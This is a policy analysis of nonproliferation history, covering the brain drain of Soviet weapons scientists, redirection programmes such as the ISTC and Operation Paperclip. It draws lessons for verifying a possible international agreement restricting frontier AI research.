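Experts could also work for foreign clients without leaving Russia. Foreign agents approached former biological weapons scientists there, often under cover of ordinary business, seeking information and designs. Issues in Science and Technology suggested that scientists might also be "moonlighting by modem", or helping foreign projects by e-mail and fax, but named no cases. In 1993 Schweitzer came across a leaflet from Sun Shine Industrial, a Hong Kong company that had arranged arms shipments to China. The leaflet advertised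 files on hundreds of former Soviet rocket, missile and nuclear experts who would work for any country that could offer reasonable pay. Six years later he still didn't know whether the company had found them jobs.

A better-documented case of work done at home comes from South Africa, which had built a few nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges worked for an engineering company that had done work for the country's enrichment programme. They arranged for a workshop near Johannesburg to make equipment for an enrichment plant in Libya. Their customer was the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold enrichment technology to other states. Libya abandoned its weapons programme in December 2003 and disclosed its suppliers, which led the authorities to the workshop in 2004, where they found the equipment packed in eleven shipping containers. Both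 men later pleaded guilty and received suspended sentences, and the workshop's owner testified for the prosecution. South Africa had given up its bomb more than ten years before the discovery, but suppliers with useful experience were still in business.

### Sales with official approval

Some of the most valuable transfers may have required no disloyalty. In 1997 United Nations inspectors in Iraq found a document describing long negotiations with an official Russian delegation. The talks had ended in July 1995 with a deal worth millions of dollars that included a 5,000-litre fermentation vessel. The Iraqis said they wanted it to make animal feed, but a similar plant had produced biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War. Nobody established whether Russia delivered the vessel.

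Schweitzer thought that few weapons scientists who still had jobs would have dealt with an unknown foreigner unless Moscow allowed it. But he also thought the security services might read the secrecy rules more loosely if officials considered the price right. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia as Rogue Proliferator* goes further and treats Russian sales of missile stages, launch technology and similar goods as deliberate state policy. A ministry's deal does not show that the ministry meant to spread weapons, since officials short of money may have avoided asking what the customer wanted. Either way, a grant to the scientist would not have prevented the sale, and a loyal scientist might have helped to carry it out.

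### Why a lone expert may transfer little

If weapons skill belongs mainly to teams and places, one emigrant leaves most of it behind. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, made this case for nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The American warhead designers they interviewed described a craft that depended heavily on judgement. Computer programs could not model a warhead perfectly, so designers had to know how far to trust them, which they learned by working with older designers and comparing predictions with test results. Drawings do not teach this judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat part of the original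 research.

They also pointed out that copying the bomb had taken longer than inventing it. The Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the design, but Soviet scientists did not test their copy until August 1949. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, decided in 1947 to build its own bomb, and tested it in 1952. The comparison is not entirely fair, because both countries first had to make plutonium, which would have taken years even if they had understood the design perfectly.

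Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons programmes, made a similar argument in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Living organisms are sensitive to small changes in equipment and routine, so a method that works in one laboratory often fails in the next. One of her examples is the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which had to produce a weapon already developed at another Soviet facility. The plant received the written procedures and experienced staff but still needed several years to succeed. She also stresses management, because people in a secret programme who could solve each other's problems may not be allowed to talk. A foreign recruit would probably meet the same obstacle.

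However, biologists can take samples of the material they work on, which nuclear physicists usually can't. Domaradskij wrote that in 1984 a scientist who moved from a military institute to a civilian one brought a stolen sample of a bacterial strain with him because he wanted to finish his doctorate. Tests matched his culture to the institute he had left. Such a sample saves its new owner the work of developing the strain, but not of turning it into a weapon.

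### Cases where outside experts helped

A. Q. Khan's case is the strongest evidence against relying on this protection. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He went home to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers, and the government gave him a laboratory, money and a large staff. Pakistan still took roughly a decade to be able to build a bomb. Khan made a great difference, but he brought documents as well as skill, and the state spent years building the team he lacked.

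Schweitzer suggests why one person's contribution varies so much. In the early 1990s, officials in Washington commonly estimated that the specialists who mattered were 200 nuclear scientists, 100 chemical and biological scientists and 200 rocket scientists, reasoning that only a few people could lead a weapons programme. Schweitzer called these estimates grossly wrong, because most of the countries that caused concern already had leaders, many of them trained at good Western universities, and were looking for narrower specialists to fill in technical details. Suppose a programme can't proceed without ten different skills. An expert who supplies one of them may be decisive if the programme already has the other nine, but adds very little if it has none.

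North Korea was closer to the second kind of buyer. It already had missile factories and institutes that could use a borrowed design. Some missile analysts doubt that it could have developed its missiles in so few test flights without experienced foreign help. But the Musudan, the missile that most resembles a Makeyev design, succeeded only once in a string of launches in 2016. Either few of the engineers arrived, or their help more than twenty years earlier was not enough to make the copy reliable.

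Danilenko's case is harder to interpret. The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program* reports that the IAEA judged in 2015 that Iran's bomb-related work had not advanced beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain relevant technical skills. Iran may have got no further because a lone expert transfers little, or because it ended the effort before his help could show its full value. The agency found that most of the organised work had stopped by the end of 2003, within about a year of his departure. He may also have contributed to the skills Iran did acquire.

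### What an AI researcher takes along

The argument about teams is weaker for AI, partly because a team can move together. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai worked together at Google DeepMind in Zurich. In December 2024 OpenAI hired all three to open an office there, and in June 2025 Meta hired all three from OpenAI. A missile bureau that wanted to move had to rebuild its test stands, but these researchers had to bring only what they knew, because each new employer could offer them thousands of chips, existing code and colleagues who knew how to use both.

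People also take their skills abroad openly. In 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, another large Chinese company. Researchers change employers often, and both moves were ordinary career decisions. A restraint agreement would have to define when such a move counts as a transfer of restricted knowledge. A government that began tracking these moves only after the agreement took effect would miss the knowledge people had already taken abroad.

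Emigrants may not have mattered much to DeepSeek, one of the best Chinese AI teams. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, traced the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. The team could learn a great deal without travelling because AI researchers, unlike Soviet warhead designers, publish many of their methods as papers and code that anyone can download. Experienced recruits can still help, because public papers leave out many of the details that companies regard as valuable.

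The trade-secret cases show what departing employees can take besides what they remember. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023, while preparing to run his own AI company in China. Google discovered the copying only in late 2023. The files described the chips and software that run Google's AI data centres, so a buyer could have fully exploited them only with the money and factories to build something similar. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential material before taking a job at OpenAI. Employers in such lawsuits tend to describe their secrets as more valuable than a neutral expert might.

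Known cases are also a poor sample because people who leave with only their memory will almost never appear in court. An employer can search its logs for copied files, but it has no record of what an employee remembers.

### Testing ideas without the company's chips

The value of what a researcher remembers depends on whether they can still test ideas. The best evidence is Barnett's study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which found that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100 chips. The study covered 36 innovations, all in the first stage of training, when a model learns from a very large body of text. Among the innovations that needed more compute, the amount used had doubled every year. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow this kind of progress dramatically.

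A cluster of eight chips is more than an ordinary consumer owns, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. A researcher could also rent the chips remotely from another country. This makes AI work much better suited than weapons work to the moonlighting that worried people in the 1990s.

However, Barnett's list contains only innovations that succeeded, so it leaves out the compute developers spent on ideas that failed. The warning about small experiments that Scher repeats comes from Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who lead AI work at Google. A researcher who followed it would need a much larger cluster to confirm an idea, and inspectors would be more likely to notice.

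Economists have tried to measure how far skilled labour can replace compute in AI research, with conflicting results. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour and compute were good substitutes, so a company could make up for missing chips with more researchers. When they assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models, labour and compute became complements, and extra researchers without extra chips added little. Data from four companies can't show whether researchers do need such large experiments. Scher likewise says the importance of the compute bottleneck "is not publicly established".

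The need for large tests also makes some memories more valuable. Suppose a secret project has 20 plausible ideas, only one of which works, and testing each takes 10²² operations, or about a week on sixteen H100s. Testing them in random order would take about eleven weeks on average. A former employee who remembers which idea worked reduces this to one week. If the tests need a cluster a thousand times larger, a project with sixteen chips could never run them, and that employee's memory would be its only way to learn the result. He may also be able to pass it on in one sentence, without the years of apprenticeship needed to teach a welder's skill.

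A large training run can fail in ways that only experienced engineers know how to fix, so a secret project might learn the right method from a lone researcher and still be unable to use it. But a project that already has engineers and chips, such as one a government might run in secret after signing an agreement, would be like the buyer with nine of the ten necessary skills. It might recruit someone with the tenth from a closed laboratory in the same city.

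Researchers write down their ideas and experiments because the work is difficult and memory is unreliable. Scher counts this as an advantage for inspectors, since a secret project would probably leave records that a search warrant could uncover. But a lawful laboratory's records are also useful to someone leaving it. If a company closed its frontier research and kept its experiment logs on an ordinary server, any employee with access could copy years of results showing which ideas had failed.

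## Paying scientists to do civilian work at home

An underpaid weapons scientist in Russia could talk to a foreign buyer without anyone finding out. Western governments could not prevent this, but they could offer him better-paid civilian work in his own laboratory, so that he had less reason to sell his skills. Moving weapons experts into civilian work, usually with outside money, is called redirection.

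The ISTC became the main means of moving weapons scientists into civilian work. In the 1992 agreement, which the National Research Council reprinted, its founders committed to "minimize incentives" for these scientists to spread what they knew. The agreement did not require an end to weapons research in Russia, and the centre's project contracts left scientists free to continue it at their institutes.

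### From signature to first payments

In November 1991 the US Congress set aside $400 million of defence money to help the Soviet Union secure and destroy its weapons, and American officials planned the science centre as part of that effort. Early German interest brought in the European Community, and Japan joined too. *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998) is the insiders' account. Victor Alessi had been the first American member of the centre's board and Ronald Lehman was its chairman, so their praise needs some discounting, but they are frank about the delays.

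The founders expected a quick negotiation, but in mid-1992 they had to wait while translators put the text into all the Community's official languages. The delay mattered because, by the time the parties signed in Moscow on 27 November, President Boris Yeltsin and the Russian parliament were in open conflict, and parliament refused to consider any agreement on cooperation with the West.

The founders sent staff to Moscow anyway. Glenn Schweitzer, the first executive director, and his colleagues negotiated for offices, wrote procedures and helped institutes draft proposals. After the conflict in Moscow ended, the parties signed a protocol on 27 December 1993 that let them apply the agreement provisionally, without ratification. The board adopted the centre's statute on 17 March 1994, almost sixteen months after the agreement was signed. Parliament had still not ratified the agreement in 1998.

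The staff had prepared so much in advance that the board could approve projects for thousands of scientists at its first meeting, but the money reached them much more slowly. GAO counted 114 senior weapons scientists who worked in 1994 on projects the State Department funded through the ISTC and its Ukrainian counterpart. The number rose to 333 in 1995 and 1,792 in 1996, and peaked at 6,824 in 1999.

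The ISTC itself reported a much higher total, with about 12,500 people having received some salary support from its grants by March 1996. That figure included junior staff and the grants of other countries, but the gap is so wide that it probably also included people on approved projects who had not yet been paid. The help began a year or two after the board's first approvals.

### Who governed the centre and who paid for it

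Each of the four signatories had one vote on the Governing Board. The European Economic Community and Euratom, its nuclear counterpart, signed as a single party. Under *Council Regulation (EEC) no 3955/92* (1992), the Council presidency and the European Commission each appointed one of the party's two board members.

The board decided by consensus, so any party could block a budget or a change of policy. For projects, the government of the country where the work would take place had to agree in writing, and then only the parties from outside the former Soviet Union decided. Russia could therefore keep an institute out but could not direct Western money to the institutes it preferred. The other funders could also block a project that one of them was willing to pay for alone. Armenia, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic later joined, and by 2000 they shared one rotating seat.

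An executive director and three deputies ran the daily work on two-year terms. The first two executive directors were Americans. Almost all the staff who supervised projects were Russians, and the State Department told GAO that most of them were former weapons scientists. Hollon's *From Russia, with Labs* put the whole staff at around 170.

By March 2001 the funders had put $283.2 million into ISTC projects. American agencies provided $126.6 million of this, the European Union $98.3 million and Japan $36.4 million. Other countries, including Norway and South Korea, provided $16.2 million, and private companies $5.7 million. GAO expected the Moscow and Kyiv centres together to cost a further $6.3 million to run in 2001, about a seventh of what funders had put into projects in an average year.

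Russia supplied the centre's building, utilities, security and vehicles, and paid its Russian staff. It also exempted the centre's funds from tax, the scientists' grants from income tax, and their equipment from customs duty. Grants could not cover pension or social insurance contributions, because the other three parties classed these as profit in a statement attached to the centre's statute. Russia agreed to list these contributions on each proposal as part of its own share. An institute that was months behind with wages would have struggled to pay them, so some of the Russian share may have gone largely unpaid.

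The Americans saw the centre as a short-term answer to a crisis. According to *Future ISTC Objectives and Goals*, a chapter of the National Research Council's assessment, the original plan cut US funding to zero after five to seven years. In the mid-1990s the State Department planned to give $18 million a year through 1998 and almost nothing by 2003. The United States had begun with $25 million for the ISTC in its 1992 budget. Alessi and Lehman complained that it had not matched that sum since, although the centre had taken on more countries and more kinds of scientist.

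### From proposal to payment

One group of physicists at Arzamas-16 wanted to detect leaks from gas pipelines with a laser, by comparing how strongly the air absorbed light at two wavelengths. They had the gas company Gazprom in mind as a customer. The ISTC's *Statute* (1994) required the written proposal for a project like theirs to name the project manager, describe the work and the expected results, and break down the cost of salaries, equipment, materials and travel. The institute could add up to 10 percent of direct costs, excluding equipment and travel, for overheads such as heating and electricity.

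The team applied through its institute, and the proposal went first to the Russian government with the scientists' names and specialities. Officials there decided whether to allow the project and certified which of the scientists had worked on weapons. State Department and centre officials said the governments approved most proposals. A project could not go ahead without written consent, so if a government did not answer within 30 days, the executive director could only inform the board.

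The centre then sent the proposal to the funders, and each reviewed it separately. A committee of scientific advisers had 45 days from submission, and the board then had at least another 45 to consider the proposal. So the process took about three months even when the reviewers met every deadline. A proposal that just missed a board meeting could take much longer, because the board met only two or three times a year instead of the four times the statute required. In their own 1996 review, the parties called it "difficult or impossible" for the advisers to meet their deadline.

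American officials reviewed about 1,000 proposals a year for the two centres. Advisers from the national laboratories sent each one to two or three specialists, who judged the science and reported what they knew about the applicants. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy Departments checked for military uses and for conflicts with US policy, such as an institute that worked with Iranian scientists in a sensitive field. They rejected a proposed rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. Biological projects were harder to judge, since offensive and defensive research often look alike.

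The ISTC set no minimum share of weapons scientists for its projects, so each funder made its own rule. The National Research Council reported in 1996 that the United States required 60 percent of a project's staff to have weapons experience. By 2001 the requirement had dropped to half, and the State Department would accept less if another funder shared the cost.

Before the ISTC board's meeting in March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals and found that 92 met its criteria, but it had money for only 31. It chose those with the most senior scientists, the best science or the most worrying institutes. A project with fairly weak science could get funded if officials were worried about the institute it came from.

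After the board approved a project, a staff member at the centre worked with the team to turn the proposal into a contract. Funders could ask for changes at this point, and the State Department sometimes required an American collaborator or more trips to the West. The funders owed nothing until the executive director signed.

The scientists filled in timesheets, and their institute sent the centre a financial report every quarter. After checking it, the centre paid each scientist's grant directly into his bank account. In 2001 the centres' officials told GAO that a senior weapons scientist received $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average worker earned about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. A scientist could claim at most 220 days a year, or $4,400 to $4,840. The average project in 1998 received about $320,000 and lasted 30 months.

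### Checking the work

At least once in each project, technical specialists and accountants from the centre spent a day at the institute. They interviewed scientists in private, compared timesheets with the financial reports, and looked at experiments, prototypes and databases. Between visits, centre staff had contact with a typical team about once a week, often to arrange equipment purchases or travel.

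The State Department also had the Defense Contract Audit Agency, part of the Pentagon, carry out 84 audits in 1999 and 2000. The auditors brought technical experts on 44 of them, who could judge whether scientists' logbooks and results matched the days of work they had claimed.

Most of what they found was careless timekeeping. Some scientists charged the days planned in the contract instead of the days they worked, and on many projects they had probably worked more than they claimed. Others exceeded the 220-day limit. On two projects at one Russian institute, scientists could not show enough evidence for the time they charged, and the State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute resolved the problem. In Ukraine, the most serious violation officials found was by a scientist who charged time while he was in hospital and paid the money back.

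The auditors could see little, however. They had to give 20 to 35 days' notice, so an institute had time to tidy its records. They could inspect only the project's own rooms and documents, so they could not tell whether someone else was paying the scientist for the same days. At Arzamas-16 some of the equipment was in classified areas, and officials there worried that centre staff from countries without nuclear weapons might be looking for secrets. Their worry was reasonable, because an inspector who sees enough of a weapons laboratory to rule out cheating may also learn something about weapons.

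The centre's staff were also short of time. When the National Research Council visited, each project manager oversaw about 16 projects and was also helping other scientists write proposals. The Council suggested that Western collaborators take over some of the monitoring, as they would want the project to succeed. But Russian scientists at several institutes complained that their collaborators did little, and some came for only one brief visit a year. The ISTC did not pay for collaborators' travel because it wanted as much of the money as possible to go to the scientists.

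### Three sister programmes

Ukraine did not want to belong to a centre based in Moscow, so in 1993 it signed its own agreement with the United States, Canada and Sweden, and the STCU opened in Kyiv in 1995. The agreement, as reprinted by the National Research Council, follows the ISTC's closely but adds a provision for dividing the centre's property if the agreement ends or a party leaves. The two centres chose and paid scientists in nearly the same way.

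The United States provided about 72 percent of the STCU's project money up to 2000 and about three-quarters of its running costs, compared with 45 percent and a third at the Moscow centre. The European Union joined the STCU only in 1998. The United States therefore had fewer partners to share the cost of this second centre, but without the centre many Ukrainian missile and nuclear specialists would probably have received nothing.

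The US Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention aimed to commercialize the work of former Soviet scientists. American national laboratories identified work that might sell and looked for American companies to invest in it. Projects were meant to pass through three stages, after which a company would take over and government funding would end. Parrish and Robinson reported in 2000 that few projects had got that far.

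The programme had spent $63.5 million by June 1998. According to GAO, only $23.7 million of this, or 37 percent, went to institutes in the former Soviet Union. The rest stayed in the United States, mostly at the national laboratories that ran and supervised the projects. Nobody knew how much the scientists received, because their institutes deducted overheads and the authorities took taxes. GAO also warned that some projects might have unintentionally given away defence-related information. The Energy Department later reduced the laboratories' share and dropped projects with no commercial prospects.

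Some of the money spent in America gave laboratories there a reason to stay involved in their projects, whereas the ISTC's collaborators had to pay their own way and often lost interest. But 63 percent was a large share to spend this way, and scientists who needed wages would probably have preferred the cash.

The Nuclear Cities Initiative began in September 1998, when Russia was planning to shrink its weapons complex and had asked for American help. The Energy Department tried to create jobs in the closed cities where weapons scientists lived, rather than support scientists individually. The ten cities had about 760,000 people, 122,000 of whom worked in the main nuclear enterprises, and Russian officials said they needed 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs. The Energy Department planned to spend about $550 million over five to seven years, or $11,000 to $18,000 for each job needed.

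The department fell far short of these numbers. Congress doubted the plan, gave it $7.5 million of the $30 million requested for 2000, and limited it to three cities and two warhead assembly plants. GAO found that by December 2000 the department had spent $15.9 million, about 70 percent of it in the United States. Its 26 projects employed about 370 people, mostly part-time. Most of the scientists among them still worked on Russian weapons and drew a state salary.

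About half the projects were never meant to create jobs for weapons scientists. They included deliveries of medical equipment and school exchanges, which the department said would make the cities more attractive to investors. Russian officials objected, and none of the industry representatives GAO interviewed said such improvements would make them more likely to invest. The main obstacle was that foreigners needed permission to enter the cities, and Russian authorities sometimes refused it. One commercial venture in Sarov, as Arzamas-16 is now called, succeeded without help from the US government.

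The table compares the four programmes. The figures for the Nuclear Cities Initiative come from GAO, and the others come from Parrish and Robinson.

| Programme | What it funded | Money | People | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISTC (from 1994) | Civilian research | $231 million in projects by October 1999 | about 24,000 | $9,600 |
| STCU (from 1995) | Civilian research | $32.1 million in projects by December 1999 | over 5,000 | $6,400 |
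| Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (from 1994) | Research with American laboratories and companies | about $159 million in funding since 1994 | about 6,200 | $26,000 |
| Nuclear Cities Initiative (from 1998) | Jobs and businesses in closed cities | $15.9 million spent by December 2000 | about 370 | $43,000 |

The last column is only a rough guide. The two centres' figures are the value of approved projects, which usually ran for two or three years and included equipment. The figure for Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention is all the money it received, but GAO counted only about $110 million as committed by the end of 2000, which would lower the cost to about $18,000 a person. The Nuclear Cities Initiative was new and had high start-up costs. Even so, research grants cost much less per person reached than the attempts to build businesses. The difference would matter less if the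 businesses had lasted, but very few existed by 2001.

### Paying scientists or paying institutes

The ISTC paid scientists directly because their institutes would probably have spent the money on overdue wages, without raising the salaries of the people the funders were worried about. Direct payment also left fewer opportunities for theft. One Russian scientist told the National Research Council that the ISTC, unlike many institutions in her country, "is not corrupt!"

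But the National Academies noted that directors could still take some of a grant-holder's ordinary salary and research funds and give them to others, to keep pay roughly equal. Suppose a physicist earns $100 a month from his institute and works 110 days a year on an ISTC project at $21 a day. The project adds about $190 a month. If his director then gives half his old salary to colleagues without grants, he gains only about $140, and the funders are in effect paying $50 a month to people they have never screened. That money may still be useful, because the colleagues may have dangerous skills too.

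Paying individuals also did little for the buildings they worked in. By March 1996 the microbiology centre at Obolensk, which had studied dangerous germs for the Soviet military, had five ISTC grants worth more than $900,000. Visitors from the National Research Council nevertheless found half-empty buildings and a main laboratory with poor lighting and safety doors in need of repair. Only 10 percent of the grant money was for overheads, which was too little to maintain the site. Funders may want a weapons institute to decay, but safety doors at a biological institute also protect people who live nearby.

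### Full-time or part-time pay

In the mid-1990s, ISTC grants covered about half of a researcher's time on average. At Arzamas-16 they supported about 1,200 scientists roughly half-time. But in 2000, nearly half of the 6,544 senior scientists on American projects worked on them for 50 days or fewer, and only 207 worked 200 days or more.

A scientist who worked fifty days at $21 a day earned $1,050. An average Russian earning $4 a day would have made $880 in a working year of 220 days. The scientist could earn more than a typical year's wages in ten weeks and keep his ordinary job. If he was tempted to sell his skills mainly because he could not feed his family, part-time pay could remove most of the temptation. Funders could also help four people for the price of one full-time grant.

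The National Research Council also liked the arrangement because even a part-time project brought scientists into contact with foreign colleagues. In 1995, American newspapers that had seen a draft GAO report suggested that the United States might be paying for Russian weapons work. The Council found no evidence that ISTC money had paid for such work. Yet a grant that covers half of a designer's pay makes it easier for his institute to keep him, and the institute may use the other half of his time for warheads. No audit of the project would detect this, because the project's accounts would be accurate.

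Washington could tolerate grant recipients continuing to work on weapons in Russia because Russia already had warheads, and working on them there did not spread them to other countries. Under a restraint agreement on AI, governments would want frontier AI staff to stop restricted research everywhere, including in their own country, so a grant for 50 days a year would leave most of the year unaccounted for. Even a full-time grant would not cover evenings, when a researcher with access to a small cluster of chips could still do a good deal of restricted work.

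### Research or commerce

A research grant keeps a scientist busy only until the money runs out, so funders kept trying to create businesses that might support scientists indefinitely. This was hard in Russia in the 1990s because industry had no capital to develop new inventions and many weapons scientists had never had to think about customers. The National Research Council summed up the usual attitude as "We have a product, so you should buy it."

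There were exceptions. A researcher at the Institute of Radioengineering and Electronics had started a company that made laser measuring instruments, had more orders than he could accept, and was opening a branch in Germany. At Arzamas-16, a group making tiny sensors had orders for about 150 and hoped to sell tens of thousands, but it had no factory and was still looking for a partner.

From 1997 companies and agencies could fund their own projects through the ISTC, using its tax exemption and auditors. Alessi and Lehman hoped that this Partners Program might eventually end the centre's dependence on government money. More than two dozen partners joined in the first year, including 3M, Dow Chemical and Hitachi Chemical. By December 1999 the ISTC had approved 71 partner projects worth $16.6 million. But private companies had provided only $5.7 million by March 2001, about 2 percent of all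 project money. Much of the remaining partner money probably came from government bodies such as the US Energy Department, which was also a partner.

The National Academies' committee advised against making the centre pay for itself. It thought that commercial development was outside the centre's competence, and that more companies in the laboratories would feed Russian suspicions of industrial espionage. The ISTC's rules on inventions gave the critics some grounds for complaint. The Russian institute owned its inventions, but the funder normally received an exclusive, royalty-free licence to sell them in the funder's own territory. The inventors were to get at least 15 percent of any royalties the institute earned. The institute received research money it could not have found elsewhere, but Russia was poor and had few customers, so the most valuable markets were those the funders kept.

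Making money and preventing proliferation also conflict somewhat. A rocket that launches several satellites might have found paying customers, but American reviewers rejected it because of that capability. Skills that sell well may be close to the ones that funders want to keep out of use. Italian officials avoided this conflict when they planned a smaller European version of the Nuclear Cities Initiative around 2001. They wanted to spend about $50 million over five years on environmental and energy research by older weapons scientists in two cities, and did not plan to create lasting businesses.

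Idled AI researchers would find customers more easily, since companies already want AI for medicine, robotics and drug discovery, but the conflict over skills would remain. Someone who finds a cheaper way to train a medical model may also have found a cheaper way to train a general-purpose one, which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict. Reviewers would have to make the same judgement as they did with the rocket, probably far more often.

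### One international centre or several national schemes

The ISTC agreement asked the parties to make "their best efforts" to use the centre for suitable projects, but left them free to run projects outside it, and the United States ran several programmes of its own. By 2000 the science centres, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention and the Nuclear Cities Initiative were all working in some of the same closed cities. So was the Civilian Research and Development Foundation, a nonprofit that the US government had set up in 1995, which made 19 grants there totalling about $275,000. American officials told Parrish and Robinson that having several programmes gave them a varied set of tools. Parrish and Robinson were not convinced, and thought the overlap might have led to too much money going to nuclear scientists and too little to experts in missiles and in chemical and biological weapons.

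A single centre had practical advantages. Its legal status kept its money out of the Russian tax system, which took part of the money that Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention sent to institutes. Europe and Japan also added money to what Washington contributed. Alessi and Lehman argue that Russians found it easier to accept an international organisation than an American programme, and that the centre kept working when Yeltsin's illnesses stopped other joint projects. Both had reason to favour the centre, but the National Academies' committee, which did not run it, also thought the United States was very unlikely to get such favourable terms again if it had to start negotiations over.

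The centre saved less effort on reviewing proposals, because each funder still reviewed them itself. It was also slow to start. American weapons laboratories began exchange visits with their Russian counterparts almost as soon as the Soviet Union ended, more than two years before the ISTC opened. The laboratories could not offer much money, but they could find out how bad conditions were. A government that expects to need an international centre could start with visits like these while it negotiates the treaty.

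In the ISTC, rich countries paid and a poor one supplied the scientists. In an agreement on AI, the United States and China could each afford to support their own researchers, so a joint centre would be useful mainly for letting each side check that the other's researchers were doing what their grants required. The ISTC's terms would be too weak for that. Its auditors could enter the rooms used for a project after at least 20 days' notice, and the institute could close off everything else. An AI researcher who wanted to continue restricted work would need only a laptop and a connection to chips elsewhere, and auditors would find neither by inspecting the project's rooms.

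## Taking scientists to another country

A grant left a weapons scientist in his old institute, where he could still design warheads and a foreign buyer could still find him. Governments have also tried taking weapons scientists abroad, away from their old laboratories and from other buyers. But the country that takes a scientist also gets his skills, and may become better at making weapons.

### Using experts and denying them to a rival

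After the Second World War, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union all took specialists from Germany. According to Hagmann (2023), *Physicists as reparations?*, American officials had two aims, which they called exploitation and denial. Exploitation meant using German experts to catch up in fields where the United States was behind. Denial meant hiring or removing experts to keep them from a rival, whether or not anyone wanted their work. Denial became the main aim as relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

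A government could sometimes keep scientists from a rival without giving them a job or a visa. The US Army moved 400 scientists and their families from Jena, in the Soviet zone of Germany, to Heidenheim in the American zone, where Soviet officials could not simply take them. Only a few, including several former employees of the optics company Carl Zeiss, later got work in the United States.

Some scientists crossed the Atlantic before officials had found them an employer. Editha Karl-Kroupa, a chemist known for her research on radium, arrived in June 1953 and stayed in a New York hotel while officials looked for a job for her. Most government laboratories did not want her or expected delays with her security clearance. The officials wrote to more than 20 companies before she started at Monsanto in January 1954. A wish to keep her skills from other countries explains this better than a wish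 to use them, although officials may simply have misjudged the demand for radium chemists.

### How Operation Paperclip worked

The American programme began in July 1945 as Overcast, with the stated purpose of shortening the war against Japan. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip*, people protested after Japan surrendered because former enemies were doing military work in peacetime, and in March 1946 the programme was renamed Paperclip. The name came from the clips on the files of the most valued candidates. The State Department had its own aim of stopping Germany from recovering its military strength as it had after the First World War.

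The Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency ran the programme. The National Archives' *Records of the Secretary of Defense (RG 330)* describes it as a committee with one member each from the intelligence staffs of the armed services and the State Department, supported by military intelligence officers. It compiled a dossier on each candidate. Between 1944 and 1947, Allied investigators wrote more than 3,000 reports on German research. These reports also identified the key people.

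Officials used such information to draw up target lists. A 1949 list named Austrians whose return to Austria "should be forestalled at all costs", because Vienna lay inside the Soviet zone. They included the physicists Lise Meitner, Erwin Schrödinger and Wolfgang Pauli. None of the three was a weapons designer, so whoever compiled the list seems to have chosen names partly for their fame.

Most recruits received an invitation through the American military government in Germany. Some declined because they wanted to rebuild German research. Hans Ziegler, an electrical engineer whose department had made fuses for bombs and shells, approached the Americans himself. He signed a contract with the US Army Signal Corps in March 1947 and went to its laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey. Like many recruits, he had no valid visa and lived in military custody. An officer reported regularly on his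 work and private behaviour, and investigators read his letters. In May 1949 the Signal Corps sent him across the Canadian border at Niagara Falls with an escort, so that he could re-enter the United States legally. He became a permanent resident in 1952 and a citizen in 1954.

By then Ziegler was recruiting for the army himself. In November 1952 he joined a delegation to Vienna, Heidelberg, Salzburg and Berlin that hoped to hire 60 young experts. The pay, well above what they could earn in West Germany, was a major attraction.

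Estimates of how many people came depend on which years and programmes they cover. Hagmann reports 642 arrivals between May 1945 and December 1952, and quotes the historian Michael Neufeld's estimate of about 900 Germans and Austrians in all. Popular accounts, such as Laura Schumm's for History.com, give about 1,600, which is close to the number of dossiers in the National Archives. But Hagmann notes that some of those dossiers describe people who came by other routes or never left Europe.

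The programme's security was imperfect. In 1967 a court sent William Whalen, a former director of the Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency, to prison for passing military secrets to the Soviet Union.

### What happened to the Nazi records

Schumm writes that President Truman forbade the agency to recruit members or active supporters of the Nazi Party. American officials investigated each candidate's criminal record and politics, and interviewed people who knew him. But according to Hagmann, party membership did not make anyone ineligible. Ziegler left Germany before a denazification court reached a verdict on him, and the court eventually dropped the case because he was absent.

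In *Operation Paperclip*, a review in The Space Review of a popular book about the program, Neufeld says that members of the US military recruited specialists connected to experiments on concentration camp inmates and covered up or whitewashed the specialists' Nazi records. He faults the book for focusing on such scandals. Most of the recruits were engineers, and many had not joined the party or the SS.

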